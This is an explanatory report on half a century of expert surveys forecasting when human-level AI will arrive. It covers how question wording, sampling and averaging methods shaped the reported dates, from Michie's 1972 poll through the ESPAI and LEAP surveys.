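# How survey forecasts of human-level AI have shifted, from 1972 to 2026

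## What the surveys measure, and the polls from 1972 to 2013

Human-level AI is a general label for artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses people across the board, and since 1972 researchers have polled computer scientists about when it will arrive. The typical answer moved later for half a century, from 2022 to about 2060, and then jumped earlier, to 2047, between a survey in 2022 and the next one in 2023. Some of this movement is people changing their minds, but some of it comes from changes in the questions, because pollsters have defined the target in quite different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, places the shift from mid-century toward the near term within the past five years. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is another common name for roughly the same goal.)

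### What a forecast date is

Most of these surveys ask respondents to name the year by which human-level AI has a given probability of existing, usually 10%, 50% or 90%. Someone who answers 2030, 2050 and 2100 sees a 10% chance of it by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050, and a 10% chance that it comes after 2100 or never. The 50% year is the one that gets quoted. A few pollsters asked only "when?", without a probability, and it is unclear what their respondents meant. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), an inventory by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the future of AI, treats those answers as possibly equivalent to a 50% year.

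Each respondent gives the year by which they see a 50% chance of human-level AI. Surveys usually summarize these years by their median, the middle answer when all of them are put in order. A headline such as "50% by 2040" therefore means that 2040 was the median of the years respondents gave for even odds.

The mean, or ordinary average, gives a very different result. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report both figures for a survey that the two philosophers, then at Oxford, ran in 2012 and 2013. The median of the 50% years was 2040 and the mean was 2081. They explain that extreme answers can fall in only one direction. Nobody can name a year before the present, but the form accepted any year up to 5000. With 163 dated answers, a single respondent who enters 5000 instead of 2050 raises the mean by 18 years and leaves the median unchanged. The mean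 also cannot include the answer "never", whereas the median can count it as later than any date. However, the median does not show how much respondents disagreed. They disagreed a great deal in this survey, where the standard deviation of the 50% years was 153 years.

Forecasts from different decades can be compared by calendar date or by the number of years from the poll to that date, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. The median forecast in 1972 was 2022, 50 years ahead. The median in 2012–13 was 2040, 27 or 28 years ahead. The date had moved 18 years later, but the distance to it had shrunk by more than 20 years, so experts had grown more pessimistic by the first measure and more optimistic by the second.

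Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, saw a different pattern. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), he judged by eye, from a chart that mixed surveys with individual predictions, that the median forecast had slipped by about one year per calendar year, which would keep human-level AI roughly the same number of years away. He suggested that people with no real idea will pick something between 10 and 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable and anything later seems overconfident. This is a weaker version of the familiar claim that experts always say 15 to 25 years. The two medians above do not fit a steady slippage very well, since the forecast date moved by only 18 years over 40 years. But they come from different people answering different questions, and two points are weak evidence of a trend.

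### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, a leading figure in machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, published the earliest known poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), a long *Nature* article mostly about game-playing programs, robot planning and the representation of knowledge. The poll takes up two paragraphs and one graph near the end. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field estimated how many years would pass before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie wrote that such forecasts had no objective basis yet and that one could only record "samples of subjective opinion".

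Michie printed these estimates only as a graph, so later readers have had to take the numbers off it. Kaj Sotala, who has also analysed past AI predictions more broadly, gives these counts in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*:

| Years until adult human level | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

That makes 63 answers, so the median is the 32nd when they are ordered from shortest to longest. The first 17 were 20 years or less, and the 18th to the 37th were all 50 years. The median forecast was therefore 50 years from 1972, or 2022.

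The median of 2022 is rather fragile. If six of the people who chose 50 years had chosen the open-ended option instead, there would have been no median date. The scale is also coarse. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that a respondent who thought 35 years had no option between 20 and 50 and may have rounded up, so the true median opinion could have been a good deal earlier than 2022. The poll does support the looser claim that most respondents expected to wait well over 20 years, and about four in ten expected to wait more than 50.

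Katja Grace, who later led the largest series of these surveys, found this surprising because early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism. The poll's median forecast was 50 years ahead, compared with a typical 30 to 40 years in the other polls available to Grace in 2015. The reputation may come from people who volunteered predictions in public. Sotala took the poll as a hint that such people expect human-level AI sooner than colleagues who answer only when asked, but conceded that it was a single data point.

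Müller and Bostrom print slightly different figures for the same graph (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25) and label them percentages. The figures sum to 62, which is far too low for percentages of everyone who answered but very close to Sotala's total of 63, so they look like another reading of the same counts with the wrong label. The median falls on the 50-year option in both versions.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether Michie ran the poll or only reported it. The historian Rosamund Powell has since found the questionnaire in the archives of the Rockefeller Foundation. According to Powell's *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023), Michie wrote the questionnaire and first used it in June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where ten men, mostly machine intelligence researchers, met to discuss the social implications of their work. Each participant received one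 copy for the first day and another for the last. Michie later distributed the same survey to the 67 computer scientists, so the wider poll dates from the second half of 1972.

Powell's finding also explains the shape of the answers. Michie's scale ran from 5 to 50 years, so 2022 was the latest date respondents could name. Those who were more doubtful than that were all grouped into a single category.

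### Three small polls, 2006 to 2011

The next known poll came more than 30 years later, in 2006, at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years since the summer workshop there that gave the field its name. The organisers asked attendees multiple-choice questions, which they answered on wireless voting devices. One question was about the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results, list 123 votes. Fifty people (41%) chose "more than 50 years", another fifty (41%) chose "never", and the remaining 23 chose earlier dates. The median answer was therefore later than 2056.

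The 41% who voted never are not good evidence that confidence had collapsed since 1972. The wording was extreme. "Every other aspect" of human intelligence might include consciousness, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suspicion that some voters read it that way. On the same day, the audience also voted on when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said never. The two questions are not equivalent, but the gap suggests that a good part of the 41% was reacting to the phrasing. It is also unclear who voted. The conference drew all the living participants of the original 1956 workshop, but also a group of graduate students, and Muehlhauser thinks that many of the votes came from students rather than established experts.

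The next poll, in 2009, surveyed a very different group. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, questioned 21 attendees of AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build general intelligence directly. All but four were active in AI research. They gave dates for several milestones, of which later writers usually quote passing the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to be taken for a person. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median dates for this milestone as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% (31 years after the poll) and 2075 for 90%.

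The difficulty of the Turing test milestone depends on the version of the test. Interviewers told respondents who asked to assume a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might fake a five-minute one. Respondents also disagreed about how hard the test was compared with other milestones. The median estimate for research worthy of a Nobel Prize was 2045, five years after the median for the Turing test. But *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes one expert who expected the Nobel milestone to be easier, because a machine would have to hide its superiority to pass for human.

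In January 2011, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled attendees at a conference on machine intelligence run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It received 35 responses, a rate of about 41%. It asked about a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills, which is a much higher bar than conversation. The median years for the three probabilities were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Even in this small and like-minded group, the middle half of the 50% dates ranged from 2040 to 2080.

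Between these two polls, the 50% date moved ten years later and the 90% date 75 years later. Sandberg and Bostrom described their participants as somewhat more pessimistic than the AGI-09 group. That may be right, but the task in their poll was also harder, and samples of 21 and 35 are too small to separate the effect of the participants from that of the question. Sandberg and Bostrom called theirs an informal poll of a self-selected group, to be taken with "a large grain of salt".

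### Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom wanted something broader and chose four groups. PT-AI consisted of people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI; most were theorists, many of them critical of large claims about easy progress. The AGI group had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. EETN is the Greek professional association for AI, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 was a list of the hundred most cited living authors in the field. The invitations went to 549 people and 170 replies came back, or 31%. (A person who belonged to two groups received one questionnaire but counted in both, so the number of separate individuals may be slightly lower.)

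Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which they defined as a machine able to do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". The definition refers only to what a machine can do. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they expected it to provoke resistance, and chose a new term so that the questionnaire would not seem to come from any particular camp. One expert wrote back to ask what a typical human was. In hindsight, they thought they should also have specified "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in.

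Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For each of the three probabilities, they chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". The 10%, 50% and 90% columns below give the median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Mean of the 50% years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
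| EETN | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

In the 50% row, the median for "All" is 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups have medians of 2048 or 2050. This is because AGI-conference attendees, the group most committed to building human-level AI, supplied 72 of the 170 replies (42%). They were also the most likely to reply, with a response rate of 65%, against 10% for the Greek association. Had the Greek members replied at the same rate, there would have been about 160 of them, more than all the other respondents combined. A plain average of the four group medians is seven years later than the pooled median. Müller and Bostrom allow for this in their summary by giving a range of 2040 to 2050, but people tend to quote only 2040.

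The TOP100 row is the better one to use for the opinion of established AI researchers, although it covers only 29 people. Muehlhauser singled it out as the only early sample that consisted mainly of AI scientists, did not lean toward enthusiasts, and followed an objective rule of selection. Its figures are best taken from the original paper, because AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists the TOP100 medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the medians for all four groups combined, and the TOP100 group's own median for the 50% date was ten years later.

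The comparison between groups also depends on the choice of average. The AGI attendees' median forecast for HLMI was ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors, but their mean forecast was one year later.

All of these figures exclude the "never" answers, of which there were seven to the 50% question and 28 to the 90% question. Leaving out seven hardly affects a median of 170 answers. But if the 28 were ranked after every date given, the median would move 14 places later in the ranking, and the 90% date would probably fall some way after 2075. The paper's statement that experts think HLMI very likely by 2075 therefore describes only those who thought it would become very likely at some point.

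People who never replied are a harder problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, declined with the words "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If sceptics in general refused to answer, the medians are too early. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups, and three replied. The two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than their group had. The one from PT-AI gave a date later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign in these replies that sceptics were missing, but three replies could hardly have shown it, and the people who most disliked the questionnaire were presumably the least likely to answer when pressed.

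Müller and Bostrom hoped that someone would later repeat their exact questionnaire, so that any change in the answers would reflect a change in opinion. Grace and colleagues ran the next large survey in 2016. They kept the abbreviation HLMI but changed its definition from a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person to one that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

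## Surveys since 2016 and the 13-year shift

The 2016 survey was the first wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Grace, the paper on the first wave was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

### How ESPAI works

Most earlier pollsters questioned attendees of a particular conference, whereas Grace's team starts from lists of authors. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from six venues. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, Grace (2025) explains that each author is invited individually, and that the invitation gives the topic as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk. People who worry about AI therefore have no special reason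 to open it. Before the main mailing in 2023, the team offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

Respondents see only a random selection of the questions, which is why the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents but only 1,714 usable answers about HLMI. Each answer consists of three years with a probability for each. The team fits a curve to each answer and averages the curves. The headline date of this aggregate forecast is the year in which the average reaches 50%, whereas the headline dates of the earlier polls were median answers.

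The target is also much harder than in the 2012–13 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to leave aside tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone used them for it. A machine that could do nine in ten professions at twice the human wage would have met Müller and Bostrom's definition, which set no limit on cost. It would have failed the ESPAI definition because it couldn't do every task and cost more than human workers. The move from 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 2061 in the first ESPAI therefore doesn't show that researchers had lost confidence.

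In 2016, 352 researchers took part in the survey, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. In 2022, with 738 respondents, the date was 2060. Muehlhauser thought forecasts tended to slip by a year per calendar year, which would have moved the date to 2067 by 2022. In the October 2023 survey, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

The 10% date, the early end of the forecast, moved differently. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey, so it was still two years later than in 2016.

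### Whether opinion really changed

The wording of the question cannot explain the 13-year drop. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical to those of 2022, and the exceptions Grace lists are new questions and small edits to the descriptions of some tasks. In 2022, the team recorded an answer of "never" as the latest year that any other respondent had given, but in 2023 they recorded it as 100 million years. If this change had any effect, it would have made the 2023 date later.

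Four of the six venues surveyed in 2023 were new, so the respondents changed. But NeurIPS and ICML authors, who made up 58% of the 2023 sample, gave almost the same answers as the other respondents, with 50% dates about three months apart.

Where people studied matters far more. In all three waves, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2023, the Asian-educated respondents' date was 11 years earlier than that of all other regions combined. A larger share of them would therefore have brought the overall date forward, but could not have done so by 13 years. Averaging curves always puts the 50% date of a mixed group between the dates of its parts, so even a switch from no Asian-educated respondents to all would have moved the date by only 11 years. Their actual share in 2023 was about 39%.

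More people also abandoned the survey partway in 2022 (27%) than in 2023 (5%). This hardly affected the HLMI question, since about 62% of respondents gave a usable answer to it in both waves.

Grace and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the shift, using the half of the sample who had named a number of years for each given probability. They compared averages after trimming the most extreme answers at both ends, and found that the expected wait for an even chance of HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. The p-value was .0001, which means that if opinion had not changed, a difference this large would turn up about once in ten thousand pairs of samples. Because the second survey came more than a year after the first, a wait that is 12.5 years shorter corresponds to a calendar date about 11 years earlier. The other half answered a version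 of the question that consistently produces later dates. In 2023, they put HLMI 34 years ahead, which was still closer than the whole sample had put it in 2022.

Similar researchers, asked the same question, predicted much earlier dates. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, two widely signed letters warned about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. It is hard to tell how much of the change was a response to better systems and how much to a year of news coverage.

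### The near-term tasks barely moved

ESPAI also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. These forecasts changed little between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that researchers had not concluded that the whole field was moving much faster. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was 1.0 year earlier. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 forecasts, and 15 of them still had later dates than in 2016.

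The shift was 13 years for HLMI and one year for the tasks partly because most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. The proportional change in the wait is a fairer comparison. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%. The wait until the 10% date for HLMI fell from seven years to four, or by 43%, although the date itself moved only two years earlier. If a task was ten years away in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, it was eight years away in 2023. That is a fall of 20%, just over half the fall for HLMI.

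Even so, the answers are not very consistent with one another. In the same kind of test that Grace and colleagues applied to HLMI, forecasts shifted significantly for only seven of the 32 tasks. Most of the seven involved language, such as transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions and writing a bestseller. The expected wait for AI that routinely proves publishable mathematical theorems did not shrink, although HLMI would have to include that ability. Far fewer people answered each task question, and a shift of seven years in either direction remains possible for this one. The expected wait until machines could do an AI researcher's job, however, fell by about 22 years.

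Respondents may have come to think that AI would soon take over AI research and that the remaining hard tasks would then follow quickly. Or their HLMI answers may mostly reflect a general impression of how the field is going, which ChatGPT changed. The second explanation seems likelier for most respondents, since only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Researchers' answers did shift by 13 years, but such a precise figure makes the shift look more like the result of a recalculation than it probably was.

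### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 15% of the researchers contacted took the survey, down from 17% the year before. Critics have focused on who responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the possibility of a bias "toward an alarmist perspective", while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions that researchers optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented. Alarmed and optimistic researchers probably both expect HLMI sooner than their colleagues do, so either bias would make the survey's forecast too early.

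Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median rate of 26%, but implied a rate of around 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people, and ESPAI's list was about that long. Another large survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%.

A low response rate biases a survey only if non-respondents would have answered differently. To look for differences between the two groups, the team collected public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women, people in industry and highly cited authors were less likely to have replied. Among respondents, however, neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the forecast date for HLMI. People in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. Because respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates, Grace infers that an unbiased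 sample would have expected HLMI sooner.

Much of Grace's reply is about the risk of extinction. The median estimate of that risk was 5%, both among all respondents and among those who had hardly thought about the subject, so people already worried about extinction cannot have produced the figure. A similar argument works for the dates. Suppose the 7.6% who had thought a great deal about HLMI were all enthusiasts who considered it certain by 2047. The average probability for that year was 50%, so the other 92.4% would still have given it an average of about 46%. Such enthusiasts could have moved the date by a few years at most.

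This calculation covers only people who answered. The 85% who did not might hold quite different views for reasons unrelated to citations, employer or region. But such a bias would probably have been present in 2022 as well, so it could make both dates too early without producing the drop between them.

### The missing 2024 wave and the LEAP panel

Grace's team ran the survey for the fourth time in 2024. In the FAQ that AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025, Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The latest published ESPAI forecast is therefore more than three years old.

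A more recent forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. A separate group consists of superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence.

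Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform an employee at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

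Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then said when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave 80%. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees or does so only after 2100, so they are not as close to the ESPAI date of 2047 as they look. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is only 40%, which is the 80% chance of agreement by 2100 multiplied by the 50% chance that, if it happens, it happens by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between 50% (2050) and 75% (2065), so the experts' comparable date is around 2057 or 2058. This figure is rough because it combines median answers to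 separate questions.

The LEAP target is also easier than HLMI in most respects. It excludes physical work, and a system can meet it while failing a tenth of the tasks and costing more than a person. But the system has to be on sale, and a majority of the panel has to be convinced. On balance, LEAP's experts seem to expect slower progress than the 2023 ESPAI respondents did. This doesn't necessarily mean that opinion has become more cautious since then, because the two surveys had different kinds of respondents.

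The panel's answers have moved in the other direction. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On its scale, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest, but unlike changes between ESPAI surveys, they come from the same people answering the same question.

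### Self-selected forecasters

People who seek out AI forecasting give much earlier dates. Forecasters surveyed by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, gave a median of 2030. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median year for the first general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025, according to Grace and colleagues.

It is risky to treat the views of AI safety leaders, 59 of whom answered a survey in February 2026, as the views of the field. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2100 has little reason to answer a survey about it, and even less reason to build a career on preventing its dangers. These self-selected groups could still be right, however. They have probably thought about the question for longer than most ESPAI respondents, and some of them may expect human-level AI soon because they follow the field closely.

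They also revise their forecasts quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Before this November update, the most bullish member of the group had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The milestone is much narrower than HLMI, and the forecasts come from a small team using a model, not from a survey. But the update came six months after LEAP's eighth wave closed, and the panel's forecast dates may have changed since then too.

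Another survey of AI researchers became public in the same month. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which is a view about policy rather than a forecast.

### The expert surveys side by side

Only the three ESPAI rows in this table share both a question and a method of calculating the date across different years. Their forecast fell from 45 years ahead in 2016 to 24 years ahead in 2023. The LEAP dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

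| Year asked | Respondents | What was asked | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists (Michie) | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
| 2006 | 123 voters at AI@50 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| 2009 | 21 attendees of AGI-09 | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | 35 attendees of an Oxford conference | Replacing humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
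| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27–28 |
| 2016 | 352 AI authors (ESPAI) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 AI authors (ESPAI) | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI authors (ESPAI) | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Experts on the LEAP panel | AGI in non-physical work | 2050, conditional | 24 |
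| 2026 | Superforecasters on the LEAP panel | AGI in non-physical work | 2047, conditional | 21 |

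## How question wording and averaging change the date

Question wording can shift the forecast within a single survey by far more than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Grace's team asked randomly chosen groups of respondents different versions of the question about human-level AI, and the 50% date ranged from 2040 to 2116 depending on the version. The method of combining the answers affects the 50% date less than wording does, but it has a large effect on the early and late ends of the forecast.

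### Years or probabilities

The team uses two framings to ask when something will happen. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents see three probabilities and fill in the years. In the fixed-years framing, they see three periods and fill in the probabilities. The questionnaire for the second wave, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), contains both versions of the HLMI question. The fixed-probabilities version begins "How many years until you expect" and has blanks for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. The fixed-years version begins "How likely is it that HLMI exists" and has blanks for 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent gets only one of the framings throughout the survey.

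In 2023, the forecast date for HLMI depended on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues report that the group given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date at 2040, 17 years ahead, while the group given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years ahead. Someone who sees an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "20" to the first version and "50%" to the second, so two random groups should produce roughly the same forecast. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' forecasts.

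The effect already appears in the raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, lists the median answer to each question. People asked to name the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years, while people asked to name a probability gave medians of 30% in 20 years and 50% in 40.

The first wave had the same problem. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, but those asked for the probability at 40 years typically answered 30%. Grace had also seen the effect in earlier trials on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so it isn't limited to AI researchers.

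It is unclear which framing gives more accurate predictions. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the first wave, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found that earlier forecasting research had documented the difference but offered no clear guidance on this, so they averaged over both. One possible reason for the gap is that the fixed-years version makes doubt easier to express. A sceptic can enter 0% there, whereas the other version asks for the year when the chance reaches 90%, which implies that there will be such a year.

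The mix of framings did not change between the two waves, so it does not explain the 13-year drop, although the 17-year gap between framings is wide enough that a large change in the mix could have produced all of it. The team used both framings in both waves and split respondents between them at random in equal proportions (in 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in one form and 837 in the other). Even the longer of the two waits, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 2022.

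### Tasks or occupations

Not everyone got the HLMI question. A smaller group, 774 people in 2023, answered one about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their dates were much later:

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
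| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

(The 2016 date for FAOL also appears as 2138. The original paper has 122 years in the text and a rounded 120 in the abstract, which probably explains the two versions.)

The two dates ought to be close together. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. If anything, Grace points out, FAOL has to come first, because there are tasks that are nobody's job. The median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski lists, show how far respondents were from this:

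| What respondents had to give | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. But the groups were assigned at random, so the difference in their answers must come from the questions.

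Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. They mention that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or another catastrophe to set science back would then give later dates for FAOL. But they would have to be extremely pessimistic for this to explain the gap. In the fixed-years group, the average probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the instruction were the only difference, respondents would have to see, on average, roughly a 65% chance of a disruption big enough to prevent FAOL in that time. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys, raises the simpler objection that most people probably did not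 read the wording that closely.

Another explanation is that "full automation of labor" sounds like people actually losing their jobs to machines. Both questions contain the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but it is easy to miss. The RAND Corporation's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the instruction rules out. If that mistake can get into a published review, some respondents hurrying through a 15-minute survey probably made it too. It would still be odd for most of them to expect employers to keep hiring people for half a century after machines could do the work better and more cheaply.

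The word "task" may also have misled respondents. In a preprint quoted in the same post, Grace and colleagues wrote that their question testing suggested respondents might have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. Or respondents may have taken a task to be something narrow and well specified, unlike the vaguer responsibilities of most jobs. The former employee's best guess is some misunderstanding of this kind.

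The questions asked just before FAOL may also affect the answer. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go and gave a date for it. The FAOL question came next, and full automation cannot come before the date they had just given. In 2023, the most common category of late occupation was computer and mathematical work, which includes the respondents' own.

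The HLMI group had no such preparation. According to the post, they saw a few of the easier tasks first, which might have led them to give earlier dates. But in the 2022 questionnaire, the HLMI question is in the first of seven parts and the tasks are in the fifth. It seems more likely that the HLMI group answered from a general impression of the field, while the FAOL group had a specific hard case in mind.

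This looks like the best explanation for most of the gap, because it is the largest difference in what the two groups did, but it is still a guess. The team could test it by asking some people about FAOL without the other occupations, or by asking the same people both questions, as the post suggests.

As a third approach, the team asked respondents how far their own research area had come toward human-level ability since they entered it, and extended that rate in a straight line. The median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL, but it does little to show which forecast is more accurate, because a few tasks could take far longer than the typical research area.

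The FAOL date fell by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, so the shift toward earlier dates does not depend on the choice of question. The FAOL date is also very unstable. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved only one year. The samples were small (at most 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022), and dates so far away depend heavily on extrapolation.

### From individual answers to one date

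The team gets from everyone's three points (such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years) to a headline date as follows:

1. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve, $F_i(t)$, gives person $i$'s probability of HLMI within $t$ years, for every value of $t$. It belongs to the gamma family, which has two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. The team chooses the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three answers.
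2. For each year, it takes the mean of everyone's probabilities: $\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$.
3. It finds the year in which this mean curve reaches 50%.

The 2047 date is therefore not a median answer. The difference is easiest to see with three invented experts:

| Probability of HLMI | By year 20 | By year 40 | By year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert B | 20% | 45% | 70% |
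| Expert C | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 39% | 50% | 60% |
| Median | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The mean reaches 50% in year 40. The median is expert B's forecast, which is 45% in that year and would reach 50% in about year 44 if it rose steadily. In year 20 the mean is almost twice the median because expert A is already nearly certain. By year 60 the median is higher, because A's forecast cannot exceed 100% and C's low forecast still pulls the mean down.

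Adamczewski found that the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it in the real data for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations. The median curve is therefore steeper, which makes the group look more certain about the timing.

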